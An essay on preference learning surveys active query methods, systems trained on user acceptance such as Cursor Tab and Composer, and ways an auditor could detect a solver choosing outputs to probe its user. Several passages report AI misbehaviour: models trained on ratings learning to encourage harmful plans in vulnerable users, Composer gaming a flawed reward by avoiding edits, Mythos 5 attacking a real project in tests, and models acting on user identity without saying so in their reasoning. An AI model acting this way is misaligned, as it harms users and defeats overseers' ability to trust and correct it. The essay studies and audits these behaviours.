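AMPLe needed more answers than CAPE, partly because each comparison provides at most one bit. With four attributes, AMPLe's estimates settled within 20 comparisons when the simulated user made no errors and within 40 when the answers contained some noise.

The pairs in AMPLe came from a pool. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Info-Synth, which constructs its own pairs. Info-Synth represents every item as a point in space and assumes that each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever item is closer to it. It places the pair's midpoint at its current best estimate of the user's ideal point, so that both answers are equally likely. It then separates the two items along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain.

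It still has to decide how far apart to put them. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people find it hard to choose between two nearly identical items, and also between two that have nothing in common. In their model, the probability that a user with ideal point w prefers item p to item q is

Φ( (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)) ),

where Φ can be the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Suppose a planner's ideal cost is $510 million, the solver's best estimate is $500 million, and σ₀ is 0.25. If the solver offers networks at $499 million and $501 million, the planner picks the one closer to their ideal 75% of the time. At $490 million and $510 million this rises to 98%, and at $400 million and $600 million it falls back to 75%. The best separation therefore depends on how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, and it shrinks as the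 solver learns more.

Nadagouda and colleagues ran 100 comparisons per simulated user and found that Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than random pairs did. It also beat an earlier method for constructing pairs when answers were noisy, but only slightly when they were almost error-free. This comparison favours Info-Synth because the earlier method was designed for a different model of errors.

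They also simulated an engineer tuning three settings of a robot's steering by comparing pairs of settings. Info-Synth again did best overall, but in some tests a method that picked from a pool of settings came close.

The only answers from real people were stored judgements about summaries of Reddit posts. Three people had made 1,874, 1,010 and 837 comparisons. Nobody had judged the pairs the system constructed, so it used each one to guide its choice of the best available pair from the stored pool. This matched an exhaustive search of the pool while taking much less time to choose each question. The result shows that constructing pairs can speed up selection from a pool, but not that real people would give useful answers about constructed pairs.

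Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020), in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, used single items instead of pairs, which is closer to reviewing one candidate at a time. Each item had four features from a list of 200, and the simulated user who rated the items cared about only a tenth of the 200. About two thirds of random items would contain nothing the user cared about. Random selection still did quite well, although choosing uncertain items did noticeably better, and the advantage grew when the list was longer or the user cared about fewer features. But the simulated user also named the features they liked and disliked in each item, which made every answer far more informative than a rating alone.

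### Language models that think of their own questions

In all of these systems, a formula chose each question from a defined set. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models ask informative questions without such a formula. One task was 20 Questions, with 100 hidden objects from five topics such as animals, landmarks and sports. In the other two, the models could ask up to ten questions to find out a user's unstated preferences, and then had to answer a question or summarize a text to suit those preferences. GPT-4o played the user and judged the results.

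Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%. In the question-answering task with three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but 20% to 50% on shopping. In 20 Questions, the models did much worse if they didn't know the topic. The drop was smallest for animals, because most models opened by asking something like whether the object was alive, which rules out a large share of the possibilities whatever the answer.

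Poor questions often became specific too early. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and had the answer after three questions. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region and festivals before dietary restrictions.

The benchmark has no comparison with random or fixed questions, so it doesn't measure what the models gained by choosing their questions. A fixed list that began with dietary restrictions would have found the spicy-food preference at once. The four models were also small, and much more capable models have since replaced them, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. Some newer evidence suggests that later models share the weakness. Bose and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which 29% of frontier models' attempts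 to learn a user's preferences led to a response that fitted the user worse than a generic one.

In one variation, Tsaknakis and colleagues had the model present a draft summary with each question and let the simulated user comment on the draft instead of answering. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's on Wikipedia articles rose from 67% to 80%. A comment on a draft can reveal a preference that the model's questions would have missed. A planner who explains why they discarded a network may therefore give the solver much more information than the one bit that the discard alone can provide.

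### An adaptive survey of real people

Economists have tested adaptive questions on people who answered them live. In *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues measured how people weigh risk and delay. After every answer, DOSE selects the question likely to be most informative for that participant.

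In simulations, DOSE's estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. Chapman and colleagues then used DOSE in a representative survey of 2,000 people in the United States, whose choices affected what they were paid. They report that its estimates for individuals were more accurate and more stable over time than those from the established methods, and that it was quicker to administer. They also found a stronger relationship between risk aversion and cognitive ability with DOSE, which they attribute to smaller measurement error.

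The factor of two applies only to the simulations, where the researchers knew the true preferences. Nobody knows a real participant's true attitude to risk, so researchers have to judge accuracy indirectly, for instance by whether a person's estimate is similar when they take the survey again. The survey is good evidence that adaptive questions work on ordinary people who get tired and make mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of question choice alone, because the established methods may differ from DOSE in other ways, such as how they turn answers into estimates.

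Paying people for their choices gives them a reason to answer carefully. But in an adaptive survey, a false answer may lead to more valuable choices later, so payment can also give people a reason to bluff, as the planner with the false $100 million ceiling did.

### From direct questions to accept-or-discard decisions

Most of these systems asked about preferences directly or offered a comparison. An accept-or-discard decision is a different kind of answer, so it is hard to predict how much of the systems' performance would carry over. In CAPE, each answer had six possible values and could provide up to 2.6 bits, so five answers could provide up to 12.9. An accept-or-discard decision provides at most one bit, so it would take at least 13 rounds to provide as much.

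A direct question also concerns one criterion at a time, while a candidate combines all of them. Suppose again that a user cares about three of 15 criteria, and wants one of two styles on each of the three, such as formal or casual. This gives 3,640 possible goals. Asking about one criterion yields 0.92 bits, because the user has a 10% chance of wanting each style and an 80% chance of not caring. Now suppose the system can only show finished explanations, which must adopt one style or the other on every criterion. If the user accepts only explanations that suit them on all three criteria they care about, every possible explanation has a 1 in 8 chance of acceptance. The first decision then yields 0.54 bits whichever explanation the system shows, so the system can't gain more information in that round by choosing a different one.

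But if the user accepts any explanation that suits them on at least two of the three counts, the chance of acceptance is exactly half. The decision then yields a full bit, more than the direct question did. Results from direct questions therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on what a solver could learn from decisions. How much it could learn depends on how demanding the user is, which none of these experiments varied.

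The simulated people were also unusually cooperative. They had fixed preferences and answered every question, and any errors they made followed a formula. This cooperation caused a problem in one of Bose and colleagues' tests, where the reinforcement-learning system began its questions with false claims about what the user had mentioned earlier. The language model playing the user accepted these claims, so training never discouraged the habit. A real planner would probably object or stop answering.

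Finally, the researchers supplied the hypothesis space: CAPE's 15 criteria, AMPLe's attributes and the robot's three settings. The simulated users in AMPLe and Info-Synth also had goals of the kind the system was looking for, so the true goal was always in the space. A solver that starts with no human data would have to come up with the possible acceptance rules itself. It could easily leave out the right one, as when it searches for a cost ceiling but the planner also distrusts cheap bids. These experiments provide very little evidence about how often that would happen, or about whether a solver would look for informative candidates without being designed to.

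## Systems trained on acceptance, in laboratories and in products

A solver that earns a point for each acceptance can sometimes earn more over several rounds by testing the planner first, as in the earlier example of speed and coverage. The calculation in that example identifies the best strategy, but training may not find it. Training reinforces whichever of the system's attempts earned reward, so a solver could easily settle on showing the safe network every time.

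A decision can affect a trained system in two ways. Developers can use it to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to everyone. If thousands of planners discard networks with elevated track, these updates can make the model propose fewer of them to all users. The decision can also stay in the model's context, the record of the current session that the model reads before producing its next output. If the model avoids elevated track for the rest of a session after one planner discards such a network, it has learned about that planner without any change to its weights.

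A model relies on its context to learn about one person from decisions within a session, but weight updates could still make this a habit. Training on many users could teach the model to test each new user in every session.

Developers can also update a model's weights using one person's responses. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that does this from the user's replies, without ratings or a profile. In one test, the updated model began level with the original, then won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Learning this fast does not require choosing outputs for what the user's replies will reveal, because a model can learn from replies to outputs it would have produced anyway.

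### Questions that emerged from a shared reward

The clearest laboratory case of agents learning to seek information without being designed to do so comes from Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. They trained two agents, a principal and an assistant, together, mostly on a 5-by-5 grid with ten objects of two kinds. Only one kind was worth collecting in each task, and only the principal knew which. Both agents received a point for every right object either collected and lost a point for every wrong one. The agents had ten moves per task, could communicate only by moving, and earned nothing for asking or answering.

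The assistant learned to work out the target from the principal's movements. In one version, each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4 points, so the principal had good reason to leave the work to the assistant. The pair averaged 3.6 points, of which the assistant collected 3.2, whereas a principal working alone averaged 1.2. The assistant could even learn from the principal standing still. Replacing the assistant with one that had no memory of earlier moves reduced the pair's score to 2.0.

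In another version, each agent could see only the cells next to it. The assistant followed the principal until a move revealed the target, then left to collect objects by itself.

On a smaller grid with one object, the assistant and the principal developed something close to a yes-or-no question. The assistant could see the target kind in only half of the tasks, and the principal did not know which ones. When the assistant needed help, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then went to look at the object and took one more step towards it only if it was worth collecting. The assistant earned an average of 0.5 points per task, which is the maximum if half of the objects were worth collecting. Without asking, it could have expected only 0.25, because a guess made without seeing the target kind is as likely to lose a point as to gain one.

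The skill partly carried over to games with people. Ten participants each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone, averaging 4.2 points with it and 3.8 without. The assistant misjudged the target in 12% of games. In the others, pairs of a human and an assistant did as well as pairs of trained agents.

These were favourable conditions. There were only two possible goals, so one bit was enough to tell them apart, and the principal had learned to answer during the same training. The assistant's reward also depended on whether it met the principal's goal, whereas a solver trained on acceptance is rewarded when the planner accepts, which may happen even if the network is bad.

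*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a shared reward of the same kind with far more goals. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, so identifying one would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers if all were equally likely, though real houses are much more predictable. Each time the person or the assistant places or removes a block, they earn a shared point if the change is correct and lose one if it is incorrect.

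Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built only 0% to 7% of the house, even after the researchers adjusted the reward. Most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so early training mainly teaches it to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero overcame this by separating prediction from action. The researchers trained one part of its network to predict the design, using the true designs as answers, and a search procedure used those predictions to choose actions. This assistant built 27% of the house and reduced a simulated builder's actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

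The designers therefore built learning about goals into the assistant, although the reward still gave it a reason to seek information. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. Breaking a block is much like discarding a candidate, and here one discard led the assistant to correct a whole wall. But Laidlaw and colleagues present the extra height as a mistake the assistant learned from, and do not suggest that the assistant was testing the person.

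### How much repetition and memory it takes

A planner who only accepts or discards gives much less help than a principal trained to answer. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, studied a case closer to the planner's. They trained a small language model to choose repeatedly among three options, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying out. The probabilities could change after each round, and the average number of rounds between changes varied across experiments. If a payout represents an acceptance, this number is the average number of candidates one planner sees before the next planner arrives. The model was rewarded only with the payouts and received no bonus for exploring.

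The table compares it with Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option about as often as it is likely to be the best. A score of 0 matches random choice, and 1 matches a player who already knows the best option.

| Average rounds before the probabilities change | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

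With an average of one round, earlier results were of little use and the model did about as well as chance. With an average of 30 rounds, limiting the model's memory by cutting its context from 1,024 tokens to 32 reduced its score from 0.70 to −0.05.

In this task, the model still explored when training counted only the immediate payout, although Rentschler and Roberts had expected exploration to disappear. Its choices varied with chance details of its history and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. This resembles Thompson sampling, even though training had not rewarded the model for later payouts. In a maze task, where finding the goal took many steps, counting only the immediate payout reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41. A solver could therefore vary its early candidates and become more consistent later without working out what an accept-or-discard decision would reveal.

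The training data also made exploration easier to learn. It came from random choices, so it included the results of every option, and the model didn't have to try them itself. A solver that learns from its own choices may never learn to explore. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading methods for maximizing total reward over a series of attempts get stuck without exploring if exploration lowers reward early on. In the speed-and-coverage example, testing helps only if the solver can already use the answer, so a solver that has learned neither to test nor to use the answer only loses reward when it tries a test.

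### Short-sighted training and later rewards

Developers might hope to prevent deliberate testing by the solver by scoring each output separately, so that the solver gets no credit for later acceptances. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examined how reliably such short-sighted training works. In their simplest reinforcement-learning test, an agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and adds one point at the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step, and always defecting averages −½. But if training counts only the current step, defecting always scores higher.

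Ordinary short-sighted training produced agents that defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still trained only on its current reward, but selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. The cooperation mostly disappeared when the researchers kept moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to another.

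Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, revealed the later reward without any such selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so most of its cooperation came just after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and most of its defection came just after it had defected, when the reward was −½. This made cooperation look better than it would have if the agent had mixed the two actions evenly.

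There is nothing to find out in this game, so it does not test information-seeking directly. But showing a test candidate involves a similar trade-off, since it reduces acceptances now and increases them later. If a company kept whichever version of a solver got the most acceptances over a month, this selection could favour versions that test their users, even if each training update considered only one decision.

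Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learns to predict which articles people will click. In the simulation, showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. A system rewarded for acceptance can therefore improve by making its users more predictable, as well as by learning what they already want.

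### Language models trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to it as they would to a therapist about harmful plans such as taking drugs. Some gave higher ratings if the model encouraged their plans. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

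The weight updates had encoded in the model which kinds of user approve of which responses. Applying this to one person required identifying which kind they were, and the background text that came with each conversation contained cues. It might imply, for example, that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. With only 2% of users in the vulnerable group, determining whether someone belongs to it takes just 0.14 bits of information on average, and the text supplied this before the model wrote anything. Each of these conversations contained a single reply from the model, so it could not test the user and then act on the result.

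The model therefore treated people differently without selecting outputs to gain information. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which would have left room for testing. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps, but training was unstable at the longer length, so the result is weak evidence about what better training methods would produce.

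In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) measured how often a model asks for clarification when trained with an ordinary reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for an amount without specifying the year, though the table covered two years. The model could ask a simulated user for clarification before answering, but it never did so before reinforcement learning.

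| What training rewarded | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Correct answers and informative replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Correct answers and asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The researchers rewarded informative replies by measuring how much each one increased the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigned to the correct answer. This reward is close to selection for information, but the researchers designed it to be. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model asked more often when the question was ambiguous, so some information-seeking emerged. It still missed more than 90% of the cases where asking could have helped.

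A penalty for asking does not explain this. According to *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), asking is worthwhile only when it increases expected accuracy by more than the reward deducted for the question. Li and colleagues deducted nothing for a properly formed question when they rewarded only correct answers. A more likely explanation is that the model seldom asked during training, so there were few successful questions to reinforce. Each row of figures comes from one training run, and the simulated user always cooperated.

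### Recommenders that explore on live users

Some products are designed to explore their users' interests. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Meta built for Facebook Watch, a video service with more than a billion monthly viewers, to find interests that its recommender had never tested. The system finds video creators who are new to a user but similar to ones the user already watches. It then applies Thompson sampling to the user's responses, with the stated aim of reducing uncertainty.

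For each creator, the system counts how many videos the user engaged with and how many they passed over. These counts define a probability distribution for the user's rate of engagement with that creator. The system draws a random value from each creator's distribution and shows a video from the creator with the highest draw. Suppose a user has engaged with three of four videos by one creator and has seen none by another. If the system starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the unseen creator has a 33% chance of the higher draw. If the user then passes over that creator's first three videos, the chance falls to 4%.

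In the four-week trial, exploratory videos made up about 6% of what users in the exploration groups saw. The trial separated the effect of showing these videos from the effect of training the main recommender on users' responses to them.

| Change from the ordinary service | Strong connections with creators | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Users saw exploratory videos, but the main model did not train on responses to them | +0.55% | −0.53% |
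| The main model trained on such responses, but these users saw no exploratory videos | No significant change | +0.28% |
| Both | +3.50% | No significant change |

A strong connection means that a user engaged with the same creator several times within a set period. The first row shows the short-term loss from exploring. Users in the second row benefited from other people's earlier responses, an example of learning about a population through weight updates.

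Of the products here, PIE comes closest to adaptive selection aimed at one person, because each user's responses affect which videos that user sees next in an ordinary feed. But the system learns which creators someone likes, not the goals behind those choices. Thompson sampling also differs from choosing the most informative candidate, because it rarely tests a creator who is unlikely to be the best, even when it knows little about them.

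A system can also explore to learn about the candidates. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, distinguish exploring users' interests from exploring items, and study item exploration on a large short-video platform. Their system reserved places for new and little-watched videos. The number of videos that passed 100 positive interactions in a week, after the initial boost ended, rose by 119%. Users' responses mainly helped the platform find out which videos were good. A system that shows someone an unusual candidate may therefore be learning about the candidate rather than the person.

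Commercial pressure also discourages exploring. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, tried adding random items from unfamiliar categories to its video feed. The number of new categories users encountered rose by 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. The company instead deployed a system that looks for unfamiliar categories among items that its ranking model had scored highly but the feed had no room to show. This increased new categories by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%.

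Fan and colleagues chose these items because they trust the model's high scores, so the model probably learns less from the responses than it would from responses to items it cannot predict. Random items are a poor test of selecting for information, however, because nobody chose them for what the responses would reveal. Su and colleagues also warn that ordinary trials can miss benefits of exploration that take a long time to appear.

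### Cursor Tab

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or ignores it and carries on, so Tab very closely matches an accept-or-discard solver. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on these decisions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

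In the simplified version, the model earns 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when a user rejects one, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold those below it. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

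This reward gives the model no credit for learning about the user. A halving candidate earns 0.25 on average, while a certain acceptance earns 0.75. The model should also withhold a suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance, even if the user's decision would reveal a lot. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model could show further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so it may give some weight to later events.

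Cursor trains the model with policy gradients, a family of methods that need random variation. The model behaves partly at random, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. To see why the randomness is necessary, suppose that in some situation the model shows its suggestion with probability q and otherwise shows nothing. Its expected reward is q(p − 0.25). If a single adjustable number sets q through the logistic curve, the average update to that number is proportional to

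q(1 − q)(p − 0.25).

The last factor pushes the model towards showing suggestions when p is above the threshold and towards showing nothing when p is below it. But the whole expression is zero if q is 0 or 1, so a model that always or never shows the suggestion cannot learn to do otherwise. A model that never shows it also gets no data on whether users would have accepted it.

This variation is a form of exploration, but chance determines which alternative a user sees, regardless of what that user's decision would reveal. The results go into a single update for all users. The method needs decisions on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

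The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

Tab may still adapt to one person within a session. Jain describes the model's input as the state of the user's codebase, which changes when the user accepts a suggestion but not when they reject one. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, once used rejections more directly. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. One decision could therefore affect whether the same person saw the next suggestion, but the filter did not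 look for suggestions that would reveal more about the user's goals.

### Composer and its clarifying questions

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described similar training for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. They report that Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version on a set of tests and releases it, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

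During this training, Composer began to ask more clarifying questions because of a flaw in the reward, not because it was learning to find out what its users wanted. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Suppose a risky edit has a 40% chance of earning one point and a 60% chance of losing one. Its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question and earning 0 is better, even if Composer ignores the reply. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop this.

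They do not report whether the replies improved later edits, so some of the questions may also have been useful. But the penalty alone was enough to produce the questions. In Woodward and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, asking a question increased the assistant's reward only because the assistant used the answer.

Cursor's plans would bring Composer closer to the conditions in which information-seeking emerged in the laboratory. The company expects Composer to work on longer tasks, with users judging a complete result instead of a single edit. It is also exploring versions for particular organizations, and each would learn repeatedly from the same group of people. Cursor already chooses between versions by comparing them live, which is an outer selection process like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, although it probably compares far fewer versions.

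Tab and Composer both choose what to show and learn from how people respond. The published accounts describe weight updates that combine many users' responses, and do not measure what either model learns about one user during a session. They do not show that either system designs its outputs to discover one person's goals, but they are not detailed enough to rule it out.

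## Whether selection for information can be detected

The published accounts of Tab and Composer do not show whether either model chooses outputs for what its users' responses will reveal. An auditor checking whether the planner's solver does this would probably start with the log, which lists the candidates shown and the planner's decision on each. Several patterns in the log might suggest selection for information, but ordinary processes can produce each of them.

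### Signs in the log

The most obvious sign that a solver is selecting for information is an acceptance rate near one half, because planners accept halving candidates about half the time. But a mediocre solver with a demanding planner can have the same rate. So can a solver trained the way Cursor trains Tab, to show any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. If the chances for its suggestions were spread evenly between 25% and 75%, users would accept half of them.

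Selection for information can produce other acceptance rates. In the binary search over 1,024 cost ceilings, a planner with the highest ceiling accepts all ten networks and a planner with the lowest discards all ten. In the search for an interchange site, the planner discards nearly everything.

Another sign is that the solver shows a worse candidate than it could have, since it may have held back a better network to gain information. To check this, the auditor needs to know what else the solver could have shown, perhaps by running it many times and scoring the results. Even then, the solver's search may have missed the better network. The solver may also have had another reason to show the worse one. Cursor's training method, for example, needs some random variation in what users see, and the video platform that Su and colleagues studied showed people little-watched videos to learn about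 the videos. The auditor's score may also be wrong for this planner, who might prefer a slower network for reasons that the score leaves out.

A solver that shows candidates differing in one trait at a time may be running a controlled experiment, or it may just be improving on its last version. If two networks differ only in their elevated track, and the planner accepts one and discards the other, the solver learns that the track made the difference. But many designers and search algorithms also change one thing at a time, because this keeps most of what was good about the last version. Efficient selection for information may look quite different. In the earlier example with 45 controversial features, the most informative first network contained 13 of them.

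Finally, the solver's candidates may depend on earlier decisions, as they do for any solver that improves from feedback. After a planner discards a $513 million network, a binary search moves to a cheaper one, and so does a solver that is only trying to get the next network accepted. A solver can also select for information without this dependence, for example by testing ten independent objections with ten networks that it fixed in advance.

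Finding several signs together helps less than it might seem to, because a struggling solver that repairs its last design one change at a time could easily show all four.

### How many decisions an auditor needs

Suppose the planner usually accepts 70% of what a solver shows, and the auditor wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 50%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 70% (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing if it is 50% (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of decisions is

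n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 34.5,

where 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. The auditor therefore needs about 35 decisions, or about 44 if the test must also pick up unusually high rates. A solver that always has a halving candidate identifies one of 1,024 goals in ten.

After those ten decisions, the auditor could raise the alarm if the planner had accepted four networks or fewer. This rule would give a false alarm 4.7% of the time at the usual acceptance rate, and it would catch only 38% of halving searches.

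The auditor is slower because each decision gives much less information about the solver than about the planner. A discard is 1.67 times as likely at a 50% acceptance rate as at 70%, and an acceptance is 0.71 times as likely. On average, a decision in a halving search gives the auditor 0.13 bits of evidence that the rate has changed, while it gives the solver one bit about the planner's goal. The auditor can reduce the average to a little over 20 decisions by weighing the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is strong enough.

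The delay depends heavily on the planner's usual acceptance rate. By the same approximation, the auditor needs about 13 decisions if the planner normally accepts 80% of candidates and about 150 if it normally accepts 60%. The auditor also has to know the usual rate, and has to observe decisions to measure it.

Selection for information is easier to detect when a solver has many users, because the auditor can combine their decisions. Four planners making ten decisions each provide enough data if their usual acceptance rates are similar, but by then the solver has already identified all four goals. Even then, the auditor has found only a low acceptance rate, which a mediocre solver could also have produced.

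### Replaying a session with altered decisions

The strongest behavioural test is an experiment in which the auditor saves the solver's complete state just after a decision, then runs many copies from that point. Half of the copies continue with the true record, and the other half with a record in which the auditor has reversed the decision. The auditor then compares the candidates that the two groups show next. Running many copies averages out the solver's random variation, and the groups differ only in the recorded decision, so a reliable difference in their candidates must come from it.

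In the search for a $300 million ceiling, for example, the planner accepted a $257 million network and the solver next showed one for $385 million. In a replay where the planner discards the $257 million network, the solver would show one for $129 million.

This shows that the solver's candidates depend on the planner's decisions, which cannot be proved from a log alone. It does not show that the solver chose them to gain information, because ordinary improvement from feedback also depends on decisions. The direction of the change is also a clue. After the planner accepts $257 million, a solver aiming only for the next acceptance has a good reason to stay at or below that price, so a jump to $385 million needs another explanation. The solver could be seeking information, but a contractor whose fee rises with the cost would make the same jump.

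Researchers have already replayed the sessions of advanced AI agents to answer other questions. AISI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, investigated an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express) reports that the institute gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far and let it continue. Researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An auditor could compare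 solvers in the same way to see whether one reacts to an altered decision very differently from the rest.

Asking the solver why it chose a candidate would be easier, but its answer may be unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

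The model's written reasoning may not help either. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. Claude models behaved differently towards some well-known AI researchers. For instance, they were 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat one researcher's borderline requests as suspicious. Yet the models explicitly mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning in only 0.84% of about 14,000 trials. The user's apparent identity also matters when an auditor sets up a replay, because a solver might behave differently if the session appears to belong to the auditor instead of the planner.

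Models sometimes notice that someone has edited the record. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognized inserted text that went against its own preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, and never wrongly disowned text it had written. It sometimes went back to its usual answer without reporting the edit. In separate tests on longer records of agents at work, the test software had left hidden tags in some messages. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned those messages.

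Wang and colleagues edited the model's own outputs, whereas the auditor edits the planner's decisions. If the auditor reverses an early decision and leaves the later candidates in place, those candidates may no longer look like ones the solver would have produced. Reversing only the latest decision avoids this problem.

### When both motives lead to the same candidates

If two motives produce the same output, an auditor cannot tell them apart, however many replays they run. Viappiani and Boutilier showed that this can happen by proving that the best set to recommend can also be the best set to ask about. In their laptop example, the two extreme machines are the best pair to recommend and no other pair is more informative, so an auditor who saw a shop offer them could not tell whether the shop was trying to make a good recommendation or to learn what the customer wanted.

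When the solver shows one candidate at a time, the two motives can favor different candidates. In the earlier example with a good compromise network, the compromise was the best network to recommend, but the fast network was more informative. An auditor could therefore learn more by testing the solver on problems that have a good compromise. Even on these problems, a solver rewarded only for acceptances may test the planner first if enough rounds remain for the test to increase its total acceptances.

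The auditor could deal with this by changing the number of rounds, telling one group of copies that the session is about to end and the other that it will continue. If the solver tests the planner only when more rounds remain, it was probably using the information to get later solutions accepted. If it still tests in the last round, it might be collecting information for use after the session, or it might have formed a habit in training of testing regardless of how many rounds are left.

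### Audits of recommenders with controlled accounts

Outside researchers cannot save and restart a commercial recommender, so they create accounts they control, often called sock puppets, and compare what the platform shows each one. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes the general method, in which scripts act as users and researchers record the recommendations the scripts receive.

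*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) comes closest to a replay. The researchers created more than 150 Google accounts and first used each one to play the videos that a real person had watched, for half as long as that person had watched them. Several accounts could therefore start from the same realistic history before their behaviour diverged. They could also clear an account's history and reuse the account.

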